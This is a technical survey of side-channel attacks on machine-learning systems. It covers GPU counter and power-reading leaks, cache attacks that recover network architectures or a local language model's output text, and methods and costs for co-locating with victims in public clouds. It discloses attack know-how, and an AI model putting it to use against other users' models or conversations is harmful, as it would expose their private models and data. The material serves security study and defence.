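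Administrators may reopen the counters because developers' tuning tools, such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, stop with a permission error without them. NVIDIA's documentation says that an administrator can "accept the security risk" and give other users access. *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a guide by Kambli that the GPU cloud provider Crusoe updated in March 2026, explains how to do this on a Linux machine. The change is harmless on a machine with one user, but on a shared research cluster it makes the 2018 assumption hold again for everyone with an account.

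Until recently, an administrator could not give some users access to the counters without giving it to everybody. NVIDIA's R610 drivers, which reached Linux in May 2026 according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA driver 610.43.02 arrives for Linux with Vulkan upgrades* (2026), let an administrator grant access to particular users or groups. The drivers have separate permissions for profiling within a program's own context (roughly, its own work on the GPU) and for profiling the whole device. These permissions have no effect if an administrator has used the older setting to open the counters to everybody.

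The narrower permission may not stop a program from detecting its neighbours' activity, because the 2018 spy program read only the counters for its own work. Whether that permission would be enough to repeat the attack depends on which counters it includes. The most useful ones in 2018 recorded traffic to the GPU's memory and its large shared cache, and NVIDIA may treat some of these as belonging to the whole device.

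Restrictions also differ between counters. NVIDIA's notes for a data-centre driver, *Version 418.197.02(Linux)/427.33(Windows)* (2021), give NVLink utilisation as an example of a reading that needs administrator rights. Four years later, *NVBleed* still found accessible counters that revealed communication over NVLink.

### Slowing the victim down

*Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a victim who is training a network on a GPU shared with the attacker by time slicing. Whenever the GPU switches programs, the incoming program's data displaces some of the outgoing program's data from the caches. When the spy program runs again, it has to fetch its displaced data from memory, and its performance counters record how much. The amount depends on what the victim was doing in between. A sequence classifier then infers the order of the network's layers and some of their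 settings from the series of readings.

The GPU may finish a short layer before the spy gets another reading, so the spy gives the GPU extra jobs. The victim then waits longer between turns and makes less progress between readings, which spreads each layer across more of them. Training also helps the attacker because it repeats the same sequence of layers many times.

This attack is a form of model extraction and doesn't need a list of complete networks. It is also easier to detect than reading a statistic, because it slows training. Someone who knows how long training normally takes might notice, though on a shared GPU they might attribute the delay to another user's workload.

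By the time the paper appeared in 2020, NVIDIA's Linux drivers already blocked ordinary users from reading the counters by default. The attack as described therefore needs an older driver or a machine where someone has re-enabled access. The restriction doesn't prevent an attacker from slowing the victim down to make it easier to measure, because anyone who can run jobs on a shared GPU can make other jobs wait.

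### When the attacker is the administrator

Restricting the counters does not stop an attacker who already has administrator rights. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) describes two attacks of this general kind that both recover a network's architecture.

One attack replaces the PyTorch library on the victim's system with a modified copy that works normally but has PyTorch's own profiler switched on. The profiler logs each run's operations in detail, and the researchers propose a program that converts the log into PyTorch code for the same architecture. They suggest this for cases where the model file is encrypted but the library is unprotected. But the library does the network's arithmetic, so it has to handle the decrypted weights. An attacker who can replace the library could also have it save the weights, which would be more valuable than the architecture.

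The other attack, EZClone itself, starts from an executable file that contains the victim's network. The attacker runs it on a GPU under nvprof, an NVIDIA profiler, and gets a summary of how often the program called each GPU routine and how long the calls took. The researchers acknowledge that nvprof needs administrator rights, but reply that a customer who has bought the program has those rights on their own machine, and that an edge device may have a malicious administrator. Both scenarios are reasonable, but neither involves an attacker sharing someone else's server.

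Under these conditions the attack is extremely accurate. The researchers profiled 36 image-recognition architectures 50 times each on a GPU that was doing nothing else. A random forest identified every architecture correctly in the test recordings, and several classifiers did as well with only three features:

- the total time in a routine that compares numbers
- the average time of a batch-normalisation call
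- the total time in one type of convolution.

The order of the calls didn't matter. This undermines an earlier proposal to shuffle operations or blur their timing so that the attacker can't follow the sequence.

The researchers also relaxed some assumptions. A random forest trained on networks with 1,000 output classes still identified all 36 architectures when the victims had ten classes and different weights. One recording per architecture was enough for most classifiers, so preparation took less than half an hour. Pruning, which removes a network's least important weights, made no difference to the random forest, even when it removed half of them. That may be because pruning often just sets weights to zero, so the GPU does the same multiplications as before. The researchers still assumed a fixed list of architectures, and they had the GPU to themselves, which is realistic only because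 this attacker controls the machine.

The attack may depend less on administrator rights than the paper suggests. NVIDIA's restriction stops ordinary users from profiling, but since version 10.2 of the CUDA toolkit it has again let them use tracing, which records which GPU routines a program calls and when they run. EZClone's features are call counts and durations, and the researchers used version 10.2, so an ordinary user might be able to collect much the same data. This would work for a program the user starts, but not for another user's.

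### Intel's power readings

A similar change happened to power readings on ordinary processors. Intel's chips report a running count of the energy they use through an interface called RAPL, which Linux used to expose in files that every user could read. In November 2020, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues disclosed *PLATYPUS*, a set of attacks that needed only those files for most of their results.

The readings refresh roughly once a millisecond, during which a processor executes millions of instructions, so the researchers repeated the same operation many times and averaged the readings. This let them tell which instruction was running and even something about the data, because handling more 1s than 0s uses slightly more energy. An ordinary user could recover encryption keys this way from the Linux kernel and from SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs, though it took more than a day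 of recording.

Linux's developers responded by limiting the energy files to root. On machines using SGX, the attacker can be an administrator, so Intel also issued an update that makes the reported energy on those machines less dependent on the data. A program running as root inside a container could still pass the root check, so Docker began hiding the files from containers by default in 2023.

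*PLATYPUS* didn't target neural networks. A network would in one way have been easier to attack than an encryption key, because a single run can last tens of milliseconds, long enough for dozens of readings without any averaging. But the readings cover the whole chip, so an attacker would again have needed the machine to be fairly idle. Even with the files closed, *Hertzbleed* (2022) could recover keys from timing alone, because a processor under load adjusts its clock speed according to the power it draws, and so takes slightly longer to process some data than other data.

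### What an ordinary user can still read

NVIDIA's driver includes nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that shows the state of each GPU. Ordinary users can run it, and other programs can get the same readings directly. The table covers a typical installation in which the container has access to the tool.

| Reading | Coverage and sampling | Inside a container | Inside a virtual machine with a virtual GPU |
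| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory in use | Total for the GPU; programs can ask thousands of times a second | Still the whole GPU | Only that machine's share |
| Utilisation | Share of time the GPU was busy, over the last sixth of a second to one second | Still the whole GPU | Only that machine's work |
| Power | Whole board; a one-second average on most recent GPUs, with a separate instantaneous reading | Still the whole board | Usually unavailable |
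| Temperature | Whole degrees; changes slowly | Still the whole GPU | Usually unavailable |
| Process list | Programs on the GPU and often the memory each one holds | Usually hides programs outside the container | Only that machine's programs |

These readings are much coarser than the counters. If a network takes 10 milliseconds to classify an image, a utilisation reading over a sixth of a second averages over about 17 images, so it doesn't show the order of the layers. It shows how busy the GPU is, which depends on the number of requests as well as on the network.

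Memory-use readings have the best time resolution but often reveal less than they did on the Jetson. By default, TensorFlow reserves nearly all of a GPU's memory when it starts, and vLLM, a program for serving language models, reserves most of it, so the total looks almost the same whichever model is loaded. PyTorch takes memory as it needs it but keeps freed memory for reuse, so the total tends to level off after the first few runs.

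An attacker with an account on the same machine may not need a classifier to identify a model, because the process list can reveal its name. Linux normally lets every user see the full command that started each program, and people who serve a public model often put its name in that command. Administrators can hide other users' processes, and containers normally do so.

EZClone gives a rough measure of how much clock speeds, temperature and power reveal by themselves. With only those readings, the best classifier identified the architecture in 60% of the test recordings, compared with 2.8% for guessing among 36 architectures and 100% when it used the GPU routines. Its accuracy on the training recordings was 100%, so it had partly learned features specific to those recordings. Temperature is a likely example, because it depends on what the GPU was doing beforehand.

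*Energon* (2025) reports better results than EZClone from the same kind of data, a GPU's power and temperature readings, which it collects with an ordinary user's rights. It targets transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It reports an average accuracy of over 89% in identifying the model's family, including in tests with other processes running, and also estimates features such as the number of layers. One likely reason for the improvement is that *Energon* tracks how the readings fluctuate, whereas EZClone kept only their minimum, average and maximum. The victims were publicly available models, so the result is better evidence that the attack can identify a known design than that it can recover a private one.

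NVIDIA could limit these readings to administrators, as Linux did with Intel's. That would be unpopular on shared machines, because people use nvidia-smi to see which GPU is free.

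## Attacks that rely on knowing or sharing the victim's software

Even if NVIDIA hid every reading from ordinary users, a program could still time its own memory accesses, whose speed depends partly on what other programs have recently left in the processor's cache. Researchers who use the cache to attack neural networks usually assume that attacker and victim run the same software. In some attacks, the attacker only has to know which library the victim uses and study a copy of it elsewhere. In others, both programs must use the same physical copy of the library in memory, which can be much harder to arrange.

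### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

A cache stores code and data in lines, usually of 64 bytes, and each line can go into only one small group of places, called a set. Each core has its own L1 cache, which is the smallest and fastest. All the cores on the chip share the last-level cache, which is larger and slower.

Flush+Reload exploits the way operating systems save memory. When two programs load the same library file, the system normally keeps one copy of its code in memory for both. The attacker picks a line of that code, removes it from the cache with an instruction available to ordinary programs, waits, and then times how long it takes to read the line again. A fast read means another program, presumably the victim's, has used the line since. Some systems also find and merge identical memory pages (page deduplication), which makes Flush+Reload possible between programs that loaded separate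 copies.

Prime+Probe works even if the attacker and victim don't share a copy of the software in memory. The attacker fills a cache set with its own data, waits, and times how long reading it back takes. A slow read means something displaced the data, but it could have been any program using any address that maps to the same set. On a machine with 8 GB of memory and an L1 cache of 64 sets, about two million lines of memory map to each set.

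### Counting calls in a shared framework

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepRecon, an attack that uses Flush+Reload on TensorFlow. TensorFlow has a separate function for each type of layer and runs it once for each layer of that type. The attacker watches eight of these functions, plus one that marks each new query and one that runs during training. The calls show the number of layers of each type and the order of the layers.

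Both programs used the same release, TensorFlow 1.9.0-rc0, on a single machine. The researchers studied its source code to find the functions to watch. Those functions would be at different addresses in a different release, but anyone who can load the victim's copy of a library can also read it and look up the addresses. An attacker who shares the library's memory can therefore normally learn the addresses, though it's possible to know them without sharing the memory.

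Watching one query was enough to count the steps of the eight types almost correctly. VGG-19 has 62 such steps and ResNet-50 about 170, and the paper gives average errors of 2.6 and 3.1. (A table in the paper has smaller errors, apparently because the researchers averaged ten runs before comparing them with the true counts, so overcounts and undercounts cancelled.) The order of the layers needed more correction. The recording of ResNet-50 contained mistakes, which the researchers worked around because they knew that a ResNet consists of blocks with three or four convolutional layers. An attacker facing a private design with unfamiliar blocks wouldn't have this knowledge.

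The researchers also used the counts to train decision trees to tell 13 public networks apart. The best tree identified all 13 correctly, but the average accuracy over the rounds of testing, 90.5%, is the fairer figure. When the trees identified only which of five families a network belonged to, the average was 99.4%. The researchers tested the trees on only one machine, but expect them to work on others because the number of times a function runs doesn't depend on the machine's speed. This would be an advantage over the Jetson classifiers, which needed retraining for each board.

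DeepRecon doesn't recover layer sizes or weights. According to the researchers, it works whether the network's arithmetic runs on a CPU or a GPU, because the functions they watch are in TensorFlow's core.

Flush+Reload shows that a function has run but not which program called it. Hong and colleagues used this as a defence. While the victim ran ResNet-50, they used the same library to train a decoy network with a single convolutional layer. The attacker then counted about 369 convolutional layers instead of 53. The decoys they tried increased the victim's running time by a third to a half. Another user running TensorFlow would probably disrupt the attack in the same way, so DeepRecon needs the victim to be the only heavy user of the library.

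The paper suggests that an attacker could get onto the machine through a browser extension. This seems doubtful, because the JavaScript in an ordinary extension can't flush a cache line or load the victim's library. The extension would need a separately installed program to do both.

### Inferring layer sizes from matrix multiplications

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020), in *Cache Telepathy*, recover the sizes of layers as well as their number. Frameworks often compute a convolutional layer by multiplying two matrices. One has a row for each filter, and the other has a column for each patch of the input. If a layer has 3-by-3 filters and 64 input channels, each filter becomes a row of 576 numbers. An attacker who has measured the 576, and knows from the previous layer that there are 64 channels, can calculate the filter's width:

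√(576 / 64) = 3

To measure the matrices, the attacker counts blocks. Mathematical libraries such as OpenBLAS cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the caches and process them in nested loops. Yan and colleagues checked two places in the library's code every 2,000 clock cycles, which showed them how often each loop ran. On their machine, OpenBLAS divided one dimension into blocks of 512 and split what was left evenly between the last two blocks. The attacker times a full block and one of these smaller ones, and then calculates

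m = (N − 2) × 512 + 2 × (t_small / t_full) × 512

where m is the size of that dimension, N is the number of blocks, and t_small and t_full are the two times. If a layer's output is a grid of 56 by 56 positions, m is 3,136, and OpenBLAS processes five full blocks and two of 288. The attack's estimate for a ResNet-50 layer of this size was 3,072. If a matrix is no larger than two blocks, the method gives only a range.

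The attacker has to know which library the victim uses and the block sizes it was built with, which vary with the size of the processor's caches. OpenBLAS is open source. Intel's library, MKL, is closed source, which made the attack more work, but the researchers still found its block sizes by giving it larger and larger matrices and noting when the number of loops went up.

The measurements leave some ambiguity, so the result is a list of possible architectures. The table shows how many remained.

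| Library and method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The numbers in the top row depend heavily on which architectures count as possible. For VGG-16, the researchers considered five distinct layers, each with 32 possible filter counts and 11 possible filter sizes, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², architectures. In a 2018 preprint of the same paper, Yan and colleagues started from more than 10³⁵ architectures for VGG and also ended with 16. The number of architectures left is therefore more informative than the size of the reduction, but it still depends on the researchers' decisions to round the number of filters to a multiple of 64 and to assume that filters are square.

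The attacker then has to train the remaining candidates to find the one that behaves most like the victim. Yan and colleagues estimate that each candidate takes two days to train on a GPU that costs $3 an hour. Training 16 candidates would therefore cost about $2,000, 512 would cost $74,000, and 6,144 would cost $884,000. Training 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates is impossible.

With OpenBLAS, sharing memory made no difference to the final number of candidates. Prime+Probe was noisier, but the researchers knew the timing of OpenBLAS's loops well enough to discard signals that were too short or came at the wrong time. MKL handles small matrices with a simpler loop, and Prime+Probe recovered nothing useful from it. Most of the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates come from one part of ResNet-50 with small matrices, and without that part there would be 41,472.

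The paper is about cloud services, but the researchers tested the attack on a single workstation, with both programs under one operating system and each fixed to its own core. The victim's matrix multiplications also have to run on the CPU because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the attack can't observe them on a GPU.

### Models compiled into stand-alone programs

Developers can avoid the shared library by using a deep-learning compiler such as TVM or Glow, which turns a network into its own program, with arithmetic code generated for that network. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) examines whether cache attacks still work on these programs. It argues that Flush+Reload doesn't, because there is no shared library to monitor and there are no duplicate pages to merge. An attacker also can't study the code in advance, because the compiler generates different code for each network.

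This protection depends on keeping the program file private. Flush+Reload works on any file that both the attacker and the victim can load, including the victim's program. If every user can read the file, an attacker can watch it in memory or copy it, as they could copy an unprotected model file. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read the file.

DeepCache exploits the way a compiler speeds up a neural network. The compiler arranges each layer's loops to reuse data while it is still in the cache, and the best arrangement depends on the layer's type and size. Each layer therefore produces its own repeating pattern of cache use, which Prime+Probe can detect. DeepCache extracts the pattern and the number of repetitions, then looks for the closest match in a database the attacker has built by compiling known networks. The attacker has to know which compiler the victim used and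 be able to run the victim's model, but the input can be random noise.

Liu and Srivastava (2020) had already described a Prime+Probe attack that needs no shared memory and no analysis of library code. According to Liu and colleagues, the attacker builds a network step by step until its cache pattern resembles that of the victim's network. They say the attack fails on compiled programs because the same layer can produce different code in different networks.

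DeepCache was tested on two networks that had been left out of the database. The attacker has to share a core with the victim in the L1 setting, but only a chip in the last-level setting. "Layer settings" in the table are details such as the number and size of filters.

| Cache and what the attack recovered | ResNet-18, TVM | VGG-16, TVM | ResNet-18, Glow | VGG-16, Glow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
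| L1, layer types | 95.2% | 88.2% | 94.4% | 81.3% |
| L1, layer settings | 96.2% | 89.5% | 71.9% | 87.5% |
| Last-level, layer types | 95.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last-level, layer settings | 92.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last-level cache gave better results than the L1 cache in six of the eight comparisons, although it is slower to measure and usually harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues trace most of the L1 errors to inefficient code generated by Glow. One loop runs through twice as much data as the L1 cache can hold, so every cache set looks busy to the attacker. The last-level cache is large enough to preserve the access pattern. An attacker who can only get onto the same chip may therefore do better than one who shares the victim's core.

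These results cover two public networks of about twenty steps each, so one mistake changes a score by around five percentage points. The database held the other image-classification models from the same public collection, probably including close relatives such as VGG-19. DeepCache returns the nearest entry in its database, so it gets a layer's size wrong if no entry has that size. It doesn't recover weights, and it only narrows the possible layer connections from over ten million to 16 for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18.

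The test set-up may also have helped. In the last-level setting, the attacker used huge pages, which are large blocks of memory that make it easier to find addresses in the same cache set. A locked-down system might not offer them. The test processor, an Intel i7-9700K, runs one thread per core, so in the L1 setting the two programs would have had to take turns on the same core.

### Text from a local language model

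The September 2026 preprint *Detokenization Leaks* describes an attack that combines Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe to recover the text a language model writes on the victim's computer. Language models produce text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. A tokenizer library looks up each number in a table to find the text. This lookup happens on the CPU even if the model runs on a GPU. The attacker shares the library's code with the victim but not the table. Flush+Reload on the code shows when a lookup is about to happen, and Prime+Probe on the L1 cache then shows roughly where in the table it falls.

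Cache activity gives the attacker only a very rough idea of each token. The attack sorts tokens into 64 groups according to the cache activity they cause. A group contains about 500 tokens on average for Phi-3-mini, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, and about 2,000 for Llama-3, which has 128,000. Attempts to identify a token from a single measurement succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the attack collects a sequence of groups and uses a second language model, trained for the purpose, to turn it into plausible text.

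The attacker doesn't need administrator rights but must already have:

- A program on the victim's computer that runs on the same core as the tokenizer at the same moment. Many processors allow two threads on one core, and an ordinary program can usually choose where it runs.
- Access to the tokenizer library, so that both programs use the same code in memory.
- Access to the model itself, to send prompts and see the answers. The attacker needs about 250 specially worded prompts, which take six minutes, or some 7,650 ordinary ones, which take about three hours.

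The attacker has to record training data from the victim's own running process, not a replica of the machine, and again after any restart, because the table's position in memory can change each time the model's server starts. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim runs. If the tokenizer library is also unknown, the attacker can identify it by sending prompts and watching several likely candidates.

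The researchers tested two widely used tokenizers, from llama.cpp and Hugging Face, and used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each reconstructed text meant the same as the original. Reconstructions of complete answers passed this check in 57% to 87% of general conversations and 60% to 93% of medical ones, depending on the model, the tokenizer and the computer. For the first 32 tokens of general conversations, 26% to 62% passed. The check was lenient, however, and passed one reconstruction that had turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi.

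For these assembled tests, the researchers recorded cache measurements for individual tokens and matched them to existing texts. They also attacked a live system, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, which was running Phi-3-mini through llama.cpp. The live attack's success rate for the opening of an answer was 30.1%, compared with 61.6% in the corresponding assembled test, a drop the researchers attribute to variable timing and other noise. In assembled tests on a newer Intel processor, the rates were 38.4% for Phi-3-mini and 32.0% for Llama-3.

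A 30% chance of learning what a private answer is about is a serious leak. But the paper's attacker is a program on the victim's computer, such as a desktop app or a code editor plugin. If it runs under the victim's account, it can often read the victim's files, which is where many chat programs and agents store their conversations. The side channel adds more in the fairly unusual case where the attacker has a separate account, or runs in a sandbox that hides the files but still gives access to the library and the model.

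Earlier cache attacks on local models required the attacker and victim to share more than library code. *Detokenization Leaks* notes that the attack in *I Know What You Said* needs shared pages of the model's own data and a model that looks up its input tokens on the CPU. The newer attack, in *Detokenization Leaks*, needs neither of these for the two tokenizers tested.

### Where attackers know the software and where they share its memory

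An attacker can often easily find out what software a victim uses. Many people serve models with one of a few open-source tools, and an attacker can download the same release. Some tools, such as Ollama, report their version number to anyone who can connect. Finding the details of a particular build, such as OpenBLAS's block sizes, takes more work.

The attacks differ in how much they need beyond this knowledge.

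| Attack | What the attacker must know | What both programs must share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepRecon, by Hong and colleagues | Framework and release | Library code and last-level cache |
| Cache Telepathy with Flush+Reload, by Yan and colleagues | Mathematical library and its block sizes | Library code and last-level cache |
| Cache Telepathy with Prime+Probe | Mathematical library and its block sizes | Last-level cache |
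| DeepCache, by Liu and colleagues | Compiler | L1 or last-level cache |
| *Detokenization Leaks* | Tokenizer library, which the attacker can find by testing | Library code and L1 cache |

Published work doesn't always distinguish between sharing the victim's software and knowing it. Liu and colleagues list shared memory as a requirement of Cache Telepathy even when it uses Prime+Probe. Yan and colleagues, who developed Cache Telepathy, say that Prime+Probe doesn't require shared memory, and their Prime+Probe attack relies on knowing how the library behaves.

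An attacker on the same computer as the victim shares a library's memory if it can open the victim's copy of the file. Hong and colleagues argue that operating systems share libraries between users by default, which is true of libraries installed for the whole machine. But Python users often install TensorFlow or PyTorch in a private folder. If two people on a server each install the same release this way, Linux loads the two copies separately, even though they are identical. The attacker then can't use its own copy for Flush+Reload and must be able to read the victim's. A malicious app running under the victim's account usually can.

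Containers normally can't open each other's files, but they may still share memory. A container image is a stack of file layers. With the storage system that Docker commonly uses on Linux, containers that start from the same stored layer read the same underlying files, so the machine can keep one copy of a library in memory for all of them. Two teams that start from the same PyTorch image might therefore share its code, but they wouldn't if each had added the same release of PyTorch to a plain image, because each would have created its own layer. This sharing is most likely on an organisation's own cluster, as public services often put each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine. Sharing library code makes Flush+Reload possible in principle, but the experiments with DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy used ordinary programs on one operating system and don't show how well the attack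 would work between containers.

Each virtual machine loads its own copy of a library, so virtual machines share library code only if the host merges identical pages. Yan and colleagues say that most cloud providers turn merging off for security reasons. They mention this only in passing in a 2020 paper, relying on earlier work and naming no provider, so it is weak evidence of what any particular provider does now. The claim is still plausible, because Linux leaves page merging off by default and a provider that rents machines to strangers has good reason not to enable it.

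An attacker in a public cloud is therefore more likely to know the victim's software than to share its memory. Prime+Probe would still work without shared memory if both virtual machines used the same last-level cache, and researchers have demonstrated it in a live cloud against encryption software. Using it for Cache Telepathy or DeepCache would require the attacker to get a virtual machine onto the victim's processor and the victim to run its neural network on the CPU. The second condition excludes most services that offer large language models.

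## Getting onto the victim's machine in a public cloud

Papers on cache and GPU attacks usually begin with the attacker and victim already on one machine, and cite earlier work to show that an attacker could arrange this in a cloud. Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, point out that most side-channel research concentrates on stealing the secret and neglects the steps before it. The earlier work shows that an attacker can often get onto the same machine as a chosen customer for between 14 cents and about $25. But the researchers rented only ordinary processors, and never placed an attacker beside a victim who was using a GPU.

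An attacker with an ordinary customer account must first launch programs until one lands on a host (a physical server) that the victim is using. The provider's scheduler chooses each program's host, and providers don't publish its rules. The attacker must then confirm that a program has landed on the victim's host, because providers don't tell customers who else is using a host. An attacker who skipped this step might record hundreds of hosts without knowing which recordings included the victim.

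### Amazon's cloud in 2009

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) studied EC2, Amazon's service for renting out virtual machines. The machines' internal network addresses followed a pattern that revealed each machine's size and its zone of the data centre. Any EC2 customer could look up the internal address of a public website hosted on EC2, then rent a machine of the same size in the same zone.

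It was also easy to confirm that two virtual machines shared a host. A virtual machine's traffic first passed through a management system on its host, and that system's address was visible from outside. Two machines with the same management address were on the same host. The researchers checked this with a covert channel, in which one machine read heavily from the host's disk while the other timed its own reads. They sent a five-bit message 62 times between machines with matching addresses. It arrived intact 60 times and had one wrong bit each of the other two times.

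Launching many attack machines worked poorly. Over 18 days, 1,785 attack machines ran on only 78 different hosts, which they shared with 141 of 1,686 target web servers (8.4%). The first 510 attack machines were enough to share a host with 90% of those 141 servers, because EC2 kept assigning new machines to the same few hosts.

That habit helps an attacker who launches soon after the victim. In each of 30 trials, the researchers started one victim machine and then, within about five minutes, 20 attack machines. At least one of the 20 shared the victim's host in 12 trials. Each attempt cost a few dollars. An attacker can't normally choose when a victim starts a machine, but many services add machines automatically when traffic rises, so the attacker might trigger a launch by sending traffic. Exact timing may not matter much, because in another test, attack machines launched two days after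 the victims did about as well as those launched in the first hours.

The researchers also tried this on two companies that offered free demonstrations on EC2. They got onto the same host as RightScale's server both times. With rPath they succeeded once and later failed after several rounds, which they attributed to the host being full. An attacker can't get onto a full host, however many virtual machines they launch.

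### After providers hid their internal networks

Providers later gave each customer a private virtual network, which ended the address lookups. Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues tested EC2, Google Compute Engine and Microsoft Azure between December 2014 and February 2015 for *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (2015). None of the older ways to confirm that two virtual machines shared a physical machine still worked reliably, so they built a new one.

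Their test uses contention for memory. Processors have operations that read and change a value in memory without interruption. When the value straddles two cache lines, the processor may briefly lock the path to memory, which slows every program on the host. One virtual machine repeatedly performs such operations while another times its own memory accesses. On the researchers' own servers, memory accesses took about 3.5 times as long when the machines shared a host, even when they ran on separate processor chips.

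This is a covert channel, so it needs a program on both machines. To find a victim they didn't control, the researchers locked memory from one of their machines and timed the victim's website from another. In a test on EC2, the average response time rose from 4.66 to 10.6 milliseconds. The signal faded as they put more web servers behind the same address, and with nine it was too weak to use. A popular model service might well have more than nine servers, and if they generate text on GPUs, their response times probably depend less on the host's main memory.

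Varadarajan and colleagues compared each cloud with a data centre that places machines at random. If the victim has machines on v of N hosts and the attacker launches a machines, the chance of at least one match is

P = 1 − (1 − v/N)^a

With 1,000 hosts and ten machines on each side, this gives about 10%. With one victim machine and 20 attack machines, it gives 2%.

The real clouds were much easier to attack. On Azure, launching ten attack machines at the same time as ten victim machines produced a match in at least nine runs out of ten. EC2 never put two customers' machines on one host if they launched at the same moment, but waiting five minutes between launches was enough to get around this. With 20 machines on each side, the success rate after that delay was 88%, compared with 33% for random placement. In the smaller EC2 and Google data centres tested, every run produced a match. A run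 cost between 14 cents and about $8.

These rates come from at most nine runs of each arrangement, with one size of machine in most tests and one victim account per provider. A match with any one of the victim's machines counted as a success, so a customer with a single machine is harder to find. The measure is sensible for model fingerprinting, because the copies of a service normally run the same model and the attacker only needs to observe one.

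### Containers that the provider places

Many developers now use services such as Google Cloud Run, AWS Lambda and Azure Functions. The customer supplies a program, and the provider starts and stops copies of it as requests arrive. Customers have little say over where the copies run, which should make it harder to target a particular host, but an attacker can make the provider start hundreds of copies for very little money.

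Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, first needed to tell Cloud Run's hosts apart. Processors have a counter that starts at zero when the host boots and rises at a fixed rate, and ordinary programs can read it. The host's boot time is therefore

boot time = current time − counter / frequency

For example, if the counter is at 1.728 × 10¹⁵ on a 2 GHz processor, the host started 864,000 seconds (ten days) ago. Hosts rarely boot in the same second, so the boot time and processor model together identified a host almost perfectly. Cloud Run's newer environment hides the boot time by running each container in a small virtual machine. The researchers could still read the counter's exact frequency, which varies slightly between hosts, but on average two hosts shared each value.

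They used these fingerprints to work out how Cloud Run places containers. It assigned each account a preferred set of hosts, so 800 containers from one account landed on only 75 hosts. These sets differed between accounts, so a simple launch had a low chance of putting the attacker on the same host as another customer. But if a service repeatedly launched many containers within half an hour, Cloud Run also began to use other hosts. After six launches at ten-minute intervals, one service had reached 264 hosts. Other services from the same account spread to partly different hosts, so the attacker could use several services to cover much of a data centre.

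The researchers tried this strategy in three large American data centres and always shared a host with at least one of the victim's containers. They shared hosts with all of the victim's containers in one data centre, nearly all in another and between 61% and 90% in the third. At one point they had containers on 904 hosts, at an estimated cost of $23. They reported the findings in August 2023 to Google, which classed them as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team.

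Shao and colleagues adapted the method to Azure Functions. They deployed 64 small applications from one account, sent each a burst of requests and reached 230 hosts on average. They shared a host with the victim in all five trials, and the experiments cost less than $25 in total. Five trials is a small sample, since an attack that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about 5% of the time.

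They also found in simulations that the attacker needs a strategy that suits the scheduler. Some combinations of the two never produced a match, no matter how many functions the attacker deployed.

| Study and service | Attacker launched | Victim ran | Matched at least one victim copy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ristenpart and colleagues, Amazon EC2 | 20 virtual machines | 1 virtual machine | 40% | A few dollars |
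| Varadarajan and colleagues, Amazon EC2 | 20 virtual machines | 20 virtual machines | 88% | $0.52 |
| Varadarajan and colleagues, Google Compute Engine | 30 virtual machines | 30 virtual machines | 100% | $1.87 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Google Cloud Run | Containers on up to 904 hosts | Many containers | 100% | About $23 |
| Shao and colleagues, Azure Functions | 64 applications | 1 function | 5 of 5 trials | Under $25 in total |

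The two container studies leave the second step partly unresolved. The researchers owned the victim accounts and ran their fingerprinting code in the victim containers too, so they could compare the results. A real attacker would have to recognise the victim from its activity, which both papers assume is possible with existing techniques.

### A cache attack in a live cloud

*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the theft of a secret on Cloud Run. The researchers used Prime+Probe on a container that was signing messages with a vulnerable version of ECDSA, a standard signature method. Each signature uses a secret random number, and an attacker who learns enough of these numbers can calculate the signing key. The attack recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits in an average of 19 seconds. That time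 doesn't include getting onto the victim's host, for which the researchers relied on their earlier Cloud Run placement study.

The attack had to use the last-level cache because cloud providers generally don't let two customers use the same core at the same time. It couldn't use Flush+Reload because clouds don't merge memory pages across customers, as Yan and colleagues also noted.

On Cloud Run, other programs accessed a typical cache set 11.5 times per millisecond, about 40 times as often as on the researchers' quiet machine. This noise disrupted the preparation for Prime+Probe, in which the attacker has to find addresses that fill the right set. The best existing method succeeded 98.8% of the time on the quiet machine and 56.0% of the time on Cloud Run. Another method's success rate fell from 98.5% to 3.2%. The noise was no lower in the early morning, perhaps because providers pack programs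 onto fewer hosts when demand drops.

The attack also had to be fast, because Cloud Run stops a request after an hour at most, and some other services stop it after 10 to 15 minutes. The processor has 57,344 cache sets, and an attacker who doesn't know where to look has to prepare for all of them. The researchers estimated that this would take 14.6 hours with the best existing method. New techniques reduced it to 2.4 minutes. To find the relevant set, the researchers sent requests to the victim and looked for a set with activity at the regular rhythm of the signing code. This took about six seconds and worked 94.1% of the time.

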